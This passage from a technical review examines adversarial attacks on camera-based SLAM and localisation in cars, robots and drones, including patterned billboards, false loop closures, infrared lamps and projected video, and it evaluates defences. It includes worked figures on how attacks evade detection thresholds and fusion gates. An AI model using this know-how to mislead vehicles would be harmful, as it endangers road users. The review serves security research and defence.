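The robot tests used the same small vehicle as the projector test. When the second robot blocked its view, fewer than ten map points remained, and relocalisation took about 12 seconds. In the laboratory, the cone and board changed the scene so much that the robot did not recognise its starting place and missed a true loop closure. In the corridor, when it reached the second board, it estimated its position as being at the first.

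Lower image resolutions and higher simulated speeds barely affected the pose attack, but they reduced the number of map points and made relocalisation easier to force. The attacks also kept working when a person walked in front of the robot. Xu and colleagues contradict themselves on false loops. They explain that fewer map points leave too few similar matches for a loop, but conclude that the success rate falls as the number of map points rises. The explanation is more plausible, since a false loop needs many matches.

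Twenty repetitions are clearly better than one, but even 20 successes in 20 attempts would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true success rate is above 86 per cent. Repeating an attack on the same edited recording also measures only the variation in the software, because the light, traffic and camera path stay the same. Xu and colleagues present the success rates as bar charts and do not report how many metres the estimates moved.

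The paper leaves sunlight, rain and crowds for later work and lists two other limits. The method assumes a predictable route, so it may fail if the victim strays far from it. It also covers only systems that track sparse features, not dense or neural SLAM.

### One poster in two places

*Perceptual Aliasing++* (Ikram, Khaliq and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack on loop closure. Perceptual aliasing means two different places look the same to the software. According to Xu and colleagues, a simple patch passed all the geometric checks in ORB-SLAM and caused false loop closures indoors. Chen and colleagues class this work among attacks that use images people would easily notice.

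Such a check can fail when the same pattern appears in two places. If identical posters hang in two rooms and a robot stands 3 metres in front of the second, every match on the poster fits a position 3 metres in front of the first as well as true matches would. The rest of the room does not match, but RANSAC does not count unmatched keypoints against a position. Identical shop fronts or advertisements could have the same effect without an attacker if they supply enough of the keypoints in view.

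Xu, Han and colleagues (2022) reported an earlier test in *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles*, a survey by some of the researchers behind SLAMTricker. They edited KITTI images of a T-junction and a straight road, copying objects from one scene to the other and adding small patches to both. The resulting 34 matched keypoints were enough for ORB-SLAM2 to accept the loop and move the car's estimated position to the wrong street. The survey describes this as a feasibility test and leaves physical experiments to later work. In the SLAMTricker paper, Xu and colleagues call such conspicuous patches impractical on a real road.

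A patterned truck has to be in view when the car passes the first location and again when it passes the second, so somebody has to drive the truck from one to the other in time. Two fixed posters avoid this problem but are easier to find and remove.

### A pattern whose content moves

In *DAP*, a poster presented in 2025, Zhang and Mori placed a fixed patch at a weak point in a simulated scene and moved the picture on it in one direction. They report serious deviations in feature-based visual odometry but give no figures in their summary.

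The idea is between a billboard and the projected video of Ebine and colleagues. It would need a screen or projector, so it gives up the main advantage of print, but all the false matches can shift in the same direction. Visual odometry has no global map to limit the drift, so the same patch might have less effect on a full SLAM system.

### Control, route knowledge and other sensors

The studies differ most in what the attacker can control. Ebine and colleagues note that Chen and colleagues' patches cannot steer the estimate in a chosen direction and take some knowledge of machine learning to generate. The moving video that Ebine and colleagues use can set the direction.

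| Study | What the attacker chooses | What the attacker must know | Source of the position estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | That an error occurs | The site, from a drive in the same type of vehicle | Camera, with the use of depth unstated |
| Xu and colleagues | The type of failure and, for a false loop, the place | The route, from a recording | One GoPro in the robot tests |
| Zhang and Mori | The direction in which the pattern moves | A weak location in the scene | Simulated visual odometry |
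| Ebine and colleagues | The direction of the false motion | The planned flight path | Camera images |

Xu and colleagues call their attack controllable, and the false loop comes closest to justifying that claim. The software places the vehicle where the matching object stood, so an attacker who chooses that place also chooses the false position. For the shifted pose, they define a target pose mathematically but do not report how close the estimate came to it. Their results are better evidence that an attacker can control the kind of error than that an attacker can control its size.

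An attacker can learn the route of a bus, a delivery robot or a daily commuter more easily than that of a taxi. This knowledge goes out of date because parked cars, scaffolding and seasonal changes alter the natural keypoints. Xu and colleagues found that their robot attacks still worked after a modest change of route. Chen and colleagues recorded their sites at different times and in different weather to make their patterns less sensitive to changes in the scene.

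Neither Chen and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report a test that combined the camera with inertial sensors, wheel speed or satellite positioning to estimate position. On the BMW, satellite positioning served only to measure the error. Stereo cameras would provide scale, but repeated dots can cause errors with them too. With KITTI's cameras, a billboard 10 metres away shifts by 39 pixels between the left and right images. If the software matches a dot to a neighbour 10 pixels away, it places the billboard at about 8 or 13 metres.

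Wheel speed is a more direct check on several of these attacks. It disagrees with the camera-based estimate when the estimated path stops after 35 metres but the wheels keep turning, or when the estimate shows sideways motion but the car is stationary at a red light.

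## How well detection and defence methods work

A car can check a camera's position estimate by comparing it with wheel speed, or by examining the image itself, the geometry of the matches, or the route each frame takes from the sensor to the software. Any of these checks can miss an attack or raise a false alarm. A useful test measures both errors and includes an attacker who knows the defence and tries to avoid it.

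### Unusual texture in the image

Chen and colleagues, who put dotted billboards beside the road, also built a detector for this attack. It relies on the patterns having a much denser texture than the objects around them.

The software first converts each frame into a texture image with the Weber local descriptor. For a pixel of brightness x and neighbours of brightness xᵢ, the descriptor is

ξ = arctan( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x) / x )

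A dark dot of brightness 50 with eight neighbours of brightness 200 gives a sum of 24 and an angle of 88 degrees. A pixel of brightness 50 on a smooth wall, with neighbours of 52, gives 0.32 and 18 degrees. The formula measures relative contrast by dividing by the centre pixel's brightness, so the dots stand out in both shade and sun. A second value records the direction of the texture. To save time, the software concentrates on likely places, such as roadsides and buildings.

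The texture images then go through a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. A network trained on normal road scenes reconstructs them well but makes larger errors on unfamiliar textures, so a large error triggers an alarm.

After an alarm, the software changes how much each match counts in the pose calculation. The cost of a match with reprojection error e becomes

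c² · log(1 + e²/c²)

Here c is the match's reliability factor divided by a constant that the defender chooses. A match loses half its weight when its error reaches c pixels, so a small c makes the software give a match less weight at smaller errors.

Suppose that 60 per cent of the matches lie on a billboard and agree on a motion that is 10 pixels from the true one. If c is 3 for all matches, the average cost is 9.0 for the false motion and 13.5 for the true one, so the method chooses the false motion. If c is 1 on the billboard and 3 elsewhere, the cost of the true motion falls to 2.8 and the method chooses it instead. The published definition is the wrong way round, because it makes reliability rise with the density of the surrounding features. With c at 3 on the billboard and 1 elsewhere, the false motion would have the lower cost by a wider margin. But Chen and colleagues write that the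 method strengthens features from sparser regions, so their program presumably lowers reliability where features are dense.

The table shows the root-mean-square error of ORB-SLAM3 in metres. The clean values for the two road sites come from the earlier test because the defence test did not include a clean run.

| Test | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 07 | 3.37 | 14.50 | 4.15 |
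| RobotCar | 8.11 | 15.24 | 8.59 |
| 4Seasons, countryside | 3.22 | 11.59 | 3.67 |
| Complex Urban 28 | 9.30 | 31.05 | 12.89 |
| 4Seasons, garage | 1.60 | 8.37 | 2.02 |
| City centre, real car | 9.92 | 17.37 | 10.24 |
| Parking garage, real car | 7.55 | 13.30 | 7.02 |

The defence removed most of the added error, and none of the five programs lost tracking while it was on. But the camera set-up limits how accurate it can be, and errors of 7 to 10 metres remained on the road. It also helped some programs much less than others, and SVO Pro's error with the small robot in a corridor fell only from 9.16 to 8.60 metres.

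In 10 of the 25 tests on recorded drives, a program had a smaller error with both the attack and the defence than with neither. The reweighting may help even without an attack, or the results may vary that much between runs. A scene whose real corners are clustered, such as a dark hall with a few bright windows, would be a harder test, because the software would discount the only good matches.

### What zero false alarms in 62 scenarios means

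The detector flagged 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in 62 clean scenarios, which included ordinary billboards and pedestrians. Given this sample, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate is above 84 per cent.

There were no false alarms in 62 scenarios, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 4.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If the scenarios are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of no alarm is (1 − p)⁶², which falls to 5 per cent at p = 4.7 per cent.

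Chen and colleagues do not define the length of a scenario. If a scenario lasts a minute, a car that drives for an hour a day meets 60 of them, and a false-alarm rate of 4.7 per cent would mean about three false alarms a day. If a scenario is an 80-metre stretch of road, the length of their longest test site, the car meets 625 in an hour at 50 km/h, which would mean about 30 false alarms a day. The true rate may be far lower. To show with the same confidence that this car would have at most one false alarm a year, they would need about 66,000 clean one-minute scenarios without an alarm, or 1,100 hours of varied driving.

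Attacks are also much rarer on real roads than in the test. If one scenario in 100,000 contained an attack, a detector that caught 95 per cent of attacks and gave a false alarm in one clean scenario in 10,000 would raise more than ten false alarms for each attack it caught.

Ordinary faults could raise the false-alarm rate further. Researchers could use the graded corruptions of Hefny and colleagues to find the severity at which an attack detector starts to flag bad weather or a dirty lens as an attack.

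### Lamps that light nothing around them

Wang and colleagues built a detector for infrared lamps that needs no new hardware. In the camera's image, only a visible lamp lights the surfaces around it, so the detector checks for that light.

The detector works in three steps:

1. A small neural network finds light sources in the image, and a colour filter keeps only those close to red, including the magenta of infrared lamps.
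2. An object detector excludes surfaces that reflect infrared light well, such as car paint. The software then chooses a surface that does not, usually the road.
3. The software looks for a reflection on that surface that matches the lamp's colour and brightness. If it finds none, it classifies the lamp as infrared and warns the driver.

Wang and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.82 for the whole detector, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen infrared attack lamp as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless light 82 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 0.5. The light-source finder and the material filter each reached 0.99 on their own, so most of the loss comes from the reflection step. Wang and colleagues attribute this loss to interference from other lights at night.

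An AUC of 0.82 does not determine the false alarm rate at a usable threshold. If the scores for infrared lamps and harmless reddish lights followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half the lamps would also flag about 10 per cent of the harmless lights. A threshold that flagged only 1 per cent of the harmless lights would catch about 15 per cent of the lamps. A car's camera captures dozens of tail lights in evening traffic, so neither threshold is good enough for automatic braking. Wang and colleagues consider an AUC of 0.82 sufficient for alerting a human driver to a possible attack.

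The detector also has a narrower purpose than protecting SLAM. Its first step was trained largely on traffic lights, and the paper reports no run in which it restored the broken path in the car park. Visible lamps pass the reflection check even if they confuse SLAM in the same way.

Learned features and place recognition have even less protection. Gkeka and colleagues end their attack study by calling for defences, either in the later stages of SLAM or through separate detectors. Malone and colleagues name three types of defence that place recognition could borrow from object detection: training on attacked images, cleaning images before use, and detecting attacks from image properties such as contrast and entropy. The 2026 defence by Solanki and colleagues works against lasers in real time, but it protects object detection.

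### Moving objects, other cameras and random matches

Some systems remove moving objects before estimating the pose. In road tests by Chen and colleagues, this helped DynaSLAM in busy traffic but not against their fixed billboards. A picture projected on a wall would also get past a filter that detects cars and people.

Comparing several cameras on one car is a stronger check, because they all turn by the same angle as the car. In the earlier drift example, 30 per cent of the matches in one camera shift by 2 pixels and cause a false turn of 0.05 degrees per frame. With 200 matches per camera and one pixel of noise, the difference between two cameras' estimates has a standard deviation of about 0.1 pixels. The false shift is 0.6 pixels, six times as large, so comparison with a rear camera that cannot see the pattern would reveal the false turn in a single frame. Calibration errors and rolling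 shutters would reduce this margin on a real car.

The check fails if the attack reaches all the cameras, as lamps around a whole car park might. The check also multiplies the computing load. The 2015 ORB-SLAM took 31 milliseconds to track each image on a laptop. At that speed, tracking six cameras one after another would take almost 190 milliseconds, nearly twice the time between KITTI frames.

Xu and colleagues suggest making the software less predictable by having it choose at random among the good candidates for each map point, instead of always taking the best one, or use a random subset of the matches. They tested neither idea and warn that the first weakens matching and the second makes tracking loss more likely.

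A random subset of matches also does little against a large group of false matches that agree with each other, because the subset contains about the same share of them. If 180 of 300 matches are false and the software picks 50 at random, the false group still has a majority in about 92 per cent of frames. On a highway with few visual features, the method could itself cause tracking to fail. If a frame has 16 usable matches, keeping a random three quarters leaves 12, and ORB-SLAM3 with an inertial sensor declares tracking lost below 15.

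### Protection levels

Integrity monitoring calculates how large a position error could go undetected, rather than classifying the scene as attacked or clean. Satellite navigation has long used it, but according to *Improving Visual Place Recognition Based Robot Navigation By Verifying Localization Estimates* (2024), it has received little attention in visual navigation.

The central quantity is the protection level, which *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) defines for each direction as the largest position error that the outlier test is not expected to detect, plus an allowance for ordinary noise. If the protection level exceeds the error the task allows, such as the free space on either side of a car in its lane, the car should stop relying on the position estimate even if no fault has been detected.

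The calculation can be followed in one dimension. Suppose that k of N matches share a false shift of b pixels, and that the noise is one pixel. Least squares moves the estimate by k·b/N. The sum of squared residuals, which the test monitors, grows by

λ = k · b² · (1 − k/N)

The squared error of the estimate divided by λ is therefore k / (N·(N − k)), whatever the size of the shift. *SLAM-based Integrity Monitoring Using GPS and Fish-eye Camera* (2019) calls such a ratio the failure slope and searches for the faults that make it largest. The permitted rates of false alarms and missed detections determine the largest λ that could go undetected. If both rates are one in a thousand and N is 200, that λ is about 160. Multiplying it by the slope and taking the square root gives the protection level, calculated here for points 20 metres away and without the allowance for noise.

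| False matches assumed, out of 200 | Protection level |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 mm |
| 20 | 8 mm |
| 60 | 1.6 cm |
| 120 | 3 cm |

The protection level depends heavily on the assumed number of false matches. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* notes that designers can always assume more faulty features to get a more cautious one. If all the matches shift together, the residuals do not grow and no finite protection level exists.

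Even if the protection level is correct for each frame, the position estimate can still drift slowly. An attacker who controls 60 matches and stays just below the detection limit could move the estimate by 1.6 centimetres per frame, or 0.8 metres in 50 frames of pure visual odometry. A tighter limit would cause more false alarms, and a rate of one in a thousand frames already means 36 per hour at 10 frames per second.

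Of the checks on matches, this one comes closest to accounting for an attacker who knows the method, because it assumes the worst possible fault. Its guarantee holds only while the number of false matches stays within the assumed limit.

### Comparison with inertial sensors and wheels

A pattern in the scene cannot change wheel or inertial sensor measurements. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) use this fact in ISD-SLAM, a defence for vehicles that find their position by LiDAR. An attacker can fire laser pulses at a LiDAR to insert false points, which can mislead SLAM much as false keypoints do.

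ISD-SLAM compares the SLAM estimate with dead reckoning, which adds up measured speed and turning from a known starting point. It calculates a single measure of disagreement:

D = w₁ · E_orientation + w₂ · E_speed

The first error measures the difference in direction between the two estimates using their normalised inner product, and the second is the difference between the two speeds. Nagata and colleagues chose the weights and alarm threshold by automatic search on simulated attacks, then tested them on a different course.

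When D exceeds the threshold, the system discards the SLAM pose and continues by dead reckoning. When the attack ends, it restarts SLAM and joins the new path to the old one by assuming the vehicle moved at constant velocity during the gap. If the vehicle braked at 1 m/s² during a five-second gap, this assumption would place it 12.5 metres too far ahead, so a car should use the dead-reckoned path instead.

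In two simulated validation runs, precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 0.96 and recall (the share of attacks the system caught) was 0.97. Precision depends on how common attacks are in the test. If half of the test moments were attacks, these figures would imply false alarms in 4 per cent of the clean moments. Nagata and colleagues tested their attack on real hardware but report only simulated tests of the defence. They also say that good weights are hard to find for an unfamiliar route.

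The principle also applies to cameras. It would easily catch an attack like the one by Ebine and colleagues, in which ORB-SLAM3 reported steady movement for a stationary camera.

Three differences make the check weaker with cameras:

- A single camera has no absolute scale, so its speed cannot be compared with wheel speed until something supplies the scale. If the wheels or the inertial sensor supply it, the two speeds are no longer independent.
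- Many camera systems already fuse inertial data into the pose. The fused pose lies between the two sources, so it disagrees less with the inertial data than the camera alone would.
- Camera estimates often drift by metres without an attack, so the threshold has to be higher.

Slow drift is the hardest error to detect. In the earlier example, the heading error reached 2.4 degrees after 50 frames. The inner product of two directions that far apart is 0.9991, close to the value of 1 for perfect agreement, and the forward speeds barely differ. Comparing the turning rates directly would work better, since the camera estimate would include a turn of 0.5 degrees per second that the gyroscope does not measure. Nagata and colleagues say that ISD-SLAM suppresses abrupt errors, which its measure suits best.

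*Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Slow-Pose Drift in Offloaded Visual-Inertial Odometry* (Saha, Absur and Debroy, 2025) describes a detector for slow drift in a virtual-reality headset that sends its camera images to a server and receives poses in return. The attacker alters the returned poses, not the images. The headset compares each returned pose with the movement its own inertial sensor has measured since the last one. An autoencoder trained on 100 clean runs scores the combination, and the headset rejects poses with unusually large reconstruction errors. After 12 serious rejections in a row, it accepts the next pose anyway to stop its inertial estimate from drifting.

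| Share of poses the attacker alters | Position error without defence (cm) | With defence (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 25% | 10.3 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| 75% | 14.3 | 27.8 |

The defence worked well when up to half the poses were affected, but beyond that it gave worse results than no defence. Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to the forced acceptances, which reset the headset to false positions. Each figure is the best of ten runs, so typical results were probably worse. A car that rejects its camera images for long enough must also either rely on a drifting inertial path or accept a suspect image.

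### Which sensor to believe

A disagreement between two sensors does not show which one is wrong. ISD-SLAM always relies on the inertial data. *NIF-VIO* (2026), a camera-inertial system for robots on platforms that may be moving, relies on the camera instead. On a ship or in a lift, the inertial sensor measures the platform's acceleration as well as the robot's, while the camera measures only movement relative to the cabin. Once evidence of disagreement has built up over several frames, *NIF-VIO* stops using the inertial data for tracking until the two sources agree again.

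That rule is sensible in a lift, but it is dangerous when a projector shows the camera a false moving image, because the system would drop the sensor that could reveal the deception. A car needs a third source to determine which sensor is wrong. Xu and colleagues point out more generally that sensor fusion protects a vehicle only while most of its sensors work correctly.

Satellite positioning can serve as a third source outdoors. Even when it is accurate only to a few metres, it can expose a false loop closure that moves the car to another street, but not a sideways drift of 0.8 metres. Maps can add precision. Sato, Wang and colleagues designed LaneGuard, which uses low-quality localisation and publicly available maps to detect attacks that steer a car out of its lane. It protects automated lane centring rather than SLAM, but a car that uses SLAM has access to the same inputs. Neither method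 helps in an underground garage without satellite reception.

LiDAR works indoors, but it can also be attacked. In simulation, the attack by Nagata and colleagues caused errors of at least 3 metres in 87 per cent of runs, averaged over three LiDAR programs. Misleading a camera and a LiDAR in the same direction at the same time is much harder than misleading one of them. The next section covers attacks on the fused position.

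### Filters, shutters and authenticated frames

Hardware defences can block an attack without having to detect it. The simplest is an infrared filter, which Wang and colleagues judge more robust than their own detector because it needs no training data and works in any driving scene. They note that the filter adds cost, lets in less light at night, and changes the image's colours, so engineers have to recalibrate each type of camera. To make up for the weaker night vision, they suggest adding a LiDAR, which at about 5,000 dollars would cost far more than the filters.

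A global shutter is the direct remedy for the bands that flickering light causes. A car maker could also randomly vary when each exposure starts. With 18.5 microseconds between rows, a random delay of up to 5 milliseconds would move a band by up to 270 rows from one frame to the next. The false corners along the band would then scatter instead of moving together, which makes them easier to discard.

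Random frame timing slightly reduces accuracy. At 50 km/h, the car travels 7 centimetres in 5 milliseconds. In the image, this shifts a point 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side by about 2.5 pixels, so the software would have to use the exact time of each frame. These figures are calculations, not test results. Random timing does not protect against steady lamps, projected pictures or billboards. Nagata and colleagues recommend a similar measure for LiDAR, where random pulse timing makes it hard for an attacker to insert false points.

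Authentication protects the link between the camera and the computer, which share a secret key. The camera numbers and timestamps each frame, computes a short code from the key, image, number and time, and sends the code with the frame. The computer repeats the calculation and rejects the frame if the codes differ. An intruder without the key cannot produce a valid code for a changed image. A replayed frame carries an old number, a deleted frame leaves a gap in the numbering, and a delayed frame shows an old time if the two clocks agree.

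This stops even the replay of an earlier drive. It does not stop attacks through the lens, because the camera signs whatever it records. Electromagnetic interference that changes the voltages inside the sensor also goes undetected if it acts before the camera computes the code. Later interference on the cable makes the code invalid, so the attacker can still destroy frames but cannot alter them unnoticed.

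The main drawback is the amount of data both ends have to process. A camera with 8 million pixels, 12 bits per pixel and 30 frames per second produces 360 megabytes per second. Transmission errors also cause rejections. If one bit in 10¹² arrives wrong, such a camera loses a frame about every six minutes. The software should treat a single rejected frame as a dropped frame, and only a run of them as a possible attack.

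Encryption alone gives less protection because it hides the images but does not necessarily reveal that old images are being replayed. It can also be weak. One of the hijacked drone links described by Sharifi and colleagues used WEP, which is easily broken. They also point out that small drones can spare little space, weight or power for security, which is less of a problem in a car.

### Attackers who know the defence

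None of the detector tests above included an attack designed to avoid the detector. Chen and colleagues admit that an attacker could generate patches that look more like ordinary textures. They reply that the detector can keep learning from new attacks, but someone has to notice those attacks first. Their detector has also been tested only on their own kind of pattern, which has more texture than its surroundings, whereas a plain white van that hides real corners, as in the tests by Xu and colleagues, has less.

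The attacker in the ISD-SLAM tests knows the vehicle's route and its LiDAR model but not its software. Saha and colleagues tested their attack at four strengths. Frame-to-frame position error was largest at the third strength, at 0.31 centimetres, and only 0.06 centimetres at the strongest. Each figure is the best of ten runs, so the pattern may be chance, but very large changes may also be easier to reject. An attacker who could try several strengths would choose the one that did the most damage.

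Some defences remain nearly as effective when the attacker knows how they work. Authentication relies on a secret key, so its method can be public. A pattern on a wall can make the camera images suggest a turn, but it doesn't affect the gyroscope. An attacker who knows the alarm threshold can stay below it, but the error then grows more slowly, which gives the car more time to correct it using another source.

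### After the alarm

An alarm helps only if the car has a safe way to continue. The published methods respond in different ways.

| Method | Response to an alarm | Computing time reported | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture detector, Chen and colleagues | Warns and reweights the matches | None | Probably small |
| Reflection check, Wang and colleagues | Warns the driver | None | A needless warning |
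| ISD-SLAM, Nagata and colleagues | Switches to dead reckoning, then restarts SLAM | None | A needless restart |
| Pose check, Saha and colleagues | Rejects the pose and continues on inertial data | 5.3 ms per pose | A short inertial gap |

Dead reckoning gives a car enough time to stop. A gyroscope with a constant error of 0.01 degrees per second causes a sideways position error of ½·v·ω·t², where v is the car's speed, ω is the gyroscope error in radians per second and t is the time. At 50 km/h, the position error reaches 0.29 metres after about 15 seconds. According to an analysis cited by Nagata and colleagues, an error of that size can take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. Braking gently from that speed at 2 m/s² takes 7 seconds and 48 metres. The calculation assumes that the position was right when dead reckoning began, which is not the case if the alarm came late.

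Inertial sensors drift faster without wheel data, but trained neural networks can keep them usable for longer. *ICD-Net* (2025) adds such a network to a drone's camera-inertial system and tests it by replacing 4 to 7 seconds of images with black frames. The system stayed on course with the network, but without it drifted severely and kept producing position estimates without detecting that the images were blank. Black frames contain no false information, so the test resembles a blinded camera more than a spoofed one.

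A vehicle can also predict its motion from its own commands. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (2025) describes a drone that receives a false satellite altitude and starts to descend. The system detects that this altitude does not fit the control actions, replaces it with a prediction from a physical model, and returns the drone to a safe height. In a car, steering angle and speed predict the turning rate, which would expose a sudden jump. Detecting the slow false turn of 0.5 degrees per second at 50 km/h would require a car with a wheelbase of 2.9 metres to measure the angle of its front wheels to about 0.1 degrees.

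Stopping is not always safe, and an attacker may want the car to stop. If a detector makes cars brake whenever a certain texture appears, anyone can halt traffic with a poster of it, whether or not the poster misleads SLAM. A warning from a single image check should therefore lead to a mild response, such as slowing down and giving the camera less weight. The car should stop only when readings from other sensors also conflict with the camera's.

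Any keyframes and map points added between the start of the attack and the alarm may be false, and a restart alone does not remove them from a stored map. If the software keeps them, the car could relocalise against them the next time it drives past, even if the billboard is gone.

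## From a wrong position to a wrong driving decision

A false position estimate endangers a car only if checks against the other sensors miss it and it changes how the car drives. How large the error has to be depends on how much room the car has in its lane.

### How much error a lane allows

A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has about 0.88 metres of free space on each side. Suppose the car is in the middle but its software places it 0.9 metres too far left. The car steers right until its estimated position is back in the middle. Its true position is then 0.9 metres right of the middle, and its right side is a few centimetres over the line.

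Reid, Houts and colleagues (2019), in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived stricter limits from a safety target. They wanted automated cars to be about a hundred times safer than human drivers, which would match commercial aviation at roughly 2 fatal crashes in 10 billion miles. They assumed that one failure in a hundred leads to a fatal crash, so the target allows 2 failures in 100 million miles. They divided these equally between the vehicle's hardware and the software that replaces the driver, with localisation getting part of the software's share. They then used US lane widths, road curvature and the largest permitted vehicle dimensions to calculate how large the position error can be before the car might leave its lane.

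*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) applies a similar method to driver-assistance systems on US freeways. It divides the permitted error equally between the position estimate and the stored map.

| Task | Largest sideways error | Error in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Automated car, freeway (Reid and colleagues) | 0.57 m | 0.20 m |
| Automated car, local street (Reid and colleagues) | 0.29 m | 0.10 m |
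| Driver assistance, staying in the lane | 0.41 m | 0.16 m |
| Driver assistance, knowing which lane | 1.11 m | 0.44 m |
| Driver assistance, knowing which road | 2.26 m | 0.90 m |

If errors follow a bell curve, the freeway limit of 0.57 metres is about 5.6 standard deviations, and ordinary errors exceed it roughly twice in 100 million cases. Spoofed errors do not follow that curve, so a system can meet the 95 per cent figure on every clean drive and still have no protection against an attack.

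Engineers disagree about how strict the limits on position error should be. *Operational requirements for localization in autonomous vehicles* (2023) calls the framework of Reid and colleagues "far too restrictive" for real use because it considers only the shape of the road. On a highway, a car can drift slightly over the outermost line without danger, but the same drift towards a neighbouring lane matters more if there is no gap in the traffic there. The paper therefore makes the permitted error depend on which line is closest and how much space is beyond it.

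Even the looser limits are small compared with the errors calculated earlier. At 10 frames per second, the drift of 1.7 centimetres per frame in the visual odometry example exceeds the local-street limit after 1.8 seconds and the freeway limit after 3.5 seconds.

### When the fused position follows the camera

Fusion software usually averages its sensors and gives each one a weight proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation it assumes for that sensor. Suppose that a camera matching its images to a stored map has a σ of 0.1 metres, and a second sensor that also measures position has a σ of 0.3 metres. The camera's weight is then

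(1/0.1²) / (1/0.1² + 1/0.3²) = 100 / 111 = 0.9

An attack now shifts the camera's estimate sideways by 0.9 metres, while the other sensor stays correct. Before combining the two estimates, the software checks that they differ by no more than three standard deviations. The expected standard deviation of this difference is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32 metres, so the software accepts any difference up to 0.95 metres. The false estimate passes, and because the camera has a weight of 0.9, the fused position moves by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 metres.

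A car that steers by this position ends up about 6 centimetres from the line. The real error in the fused position is more than eight times the standard deviation of 9.5 centimetres that the software calculates for it.

If the two accuracies are reversed, the gate stays the same and the false estimate passes again, but the camera's weight is only 0.1, so the fused position moves by 0.09 metres.

| Camera σ | Other sensor σ | Camera's weight | Effect of a false 0.9 m offset | Largest shift that passes the gate |
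|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 90% | 0.81 m | 0.85 m |
| 0.2 m | 0.2 m | 50% | Rejected | 0.42 m |
| 0.3 m | 0.1 m | 10% | 0.09 m | 0.09 m |

The last column is 3σₒ² / √(σ_c² + σₒ²), where σ_c is the camera's σ and σₒ is the other sensor's. As the camera gets more accurate, this value approaches 3σₒ, so the other sensor's accuracy limits how far a false camera estimate can shift the estimated position. With a camera σ of 0.1 metres, the other sensor's σ must be at most about 0.21 metres to keep the largest shift within the freeway limit, and at most about 0.12 metres for local streets.

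The camera has more influence than this calculation suggests when it delivers estimates more often than the other sensor or when satellite reception is lost, both of which are common. If the camera delivers ten estimates per second and the other sensor one, and the software treats all errors as independent, the camera's total weight grows tenfold. A steady false offset of 0.9 metres would then move the fused position by about 0.47 metres, even in the reversed case. In a tunnel, the second estimate may come only from wheel speed and a gyroscope, so its σ grows every second and the gate widens with it.

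Real fusion software constantly recalculates the weights. The weight given to a new measurement is called the Kalman gain, after the Kalman filter, the usual fusion method. Attacks on satellite positioning show why these changes matter. *Drift with Devil* (Shen et al., 2020) studied a production-grade system that fuses satellite positions with other sensors, a design generally believed to defeat false satellite signals. According to a review of sensor attacks by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker waits for moments when the satellite input can override the more reliable sensors. The false offset started small and grew large enough to take a car off the road.

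*The Ghost Navigator* (2025) examined how the car's own motion changes the gain. The satellite input had less weight when the car stood still or braked, and cars were most susceptible when they accelerated from a standstill or cruised at high speed. In tests on two fusion systems, one of them from Apollo, attacks that took the motion into account succeeded in less time. Both studies show that a fused position can be vulnerable at some moments and not at others, which a single test at constant speed would miss. They spoofed satellite signals, so they don't measure how much weight these systems give to a camera.

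Researchers have tested few camera attacks on systems that use sensor fusion. Zhang and colleagues counted 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, only 4 of which had been evaluated this way.

### Vehicles that steered by a false camera position

Chen and colleagues measured only position errors in their billboard tests with a BMW. For a closed-loop test, they used a small robot because a car would have been too dangerous. The robot steered by ORB-SLAM3 along a corridor 2 metres wide towards a goal 8.5 metres away. Without an attack, it drove straight to the goal. The researchers then put a 30-centimetre patterned square on a rubbish bin. After the robot reached it, the SLAM map showed the corridor ahead as curved, and the robot turned towards the wall.

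The evidence for the collision is a drawing in which the SLAM path crosses the wall. The experiment deliberately made that path false, so it is weaker evidence than a measured path would be. The change of course is better established. Chen and colleagues also point out that the attack could become less effective once the vehicle leaves its course, because the camera then views the pattern from angles it was not designed for.

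Ebine and colleagues tested their moving video on a simulated drone in a warehouse. The drone took off 60 metres from a screen and followed a line of waypoints 3 metres above the floor. A controller compared the position estimated by ORB-SLAM3 with this line and corrected the drone's height and sideways position, while its forward speed rose to 5 metres per second. The video moved downwards, so ORB-SLAM3 estimated that the drone was rising, and the controller steered it down. With a 9 by 12 metre screen, the drone ended about 70 metres below its starting point, though the paper's conclusion gives about 60.

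The simulation evidently let the drone pass through the floor, since the drone started there and descended 70 metres. A real drone would have crashed after the first 3 metres. The 70-metre figure measures how far the controller would have followed the false position with nothing in the way. The clean run was also inaccurate. Ebine and colleagues attribute a gap between the true and estimated paths to ORB-SLAM3's usual indoor error of several metres, which is as large as the planned height.

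Smaller screens caused smaller deviations because they filled much of the camera's view for less time. The simulated camera copied a RealSense model whose colour camera sees about 69 by 42 degrees. Given these angles, the largest screen fills half the view from about 14 metres away, and the smallest, 3 by 4 metres, from about 5. At full speed, the drone is that close to the largest screen for about 3 seconds and to the smallest for about 1 second. Ebine and colleagues caution that they used a simplified flight model and a controller that few drones use, and that commercial drones may filter the position estimate or combine it with data from other sensors. A height sensor alone would be enough to detect a false climb.

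Brand, Naeh and Teitelman (2022), in *Adversarial Attack Against Image-Based Localization Neural Networks*, studied a wrong turn instead of a crash. Their simulated car had no SLAM. A neural network trained on images of a virtual city, about 1.4 by 1.1 kilometres, estimated the car's position from one image at a time. One module used this position to decide when to turn, and another kept the car in its lane.

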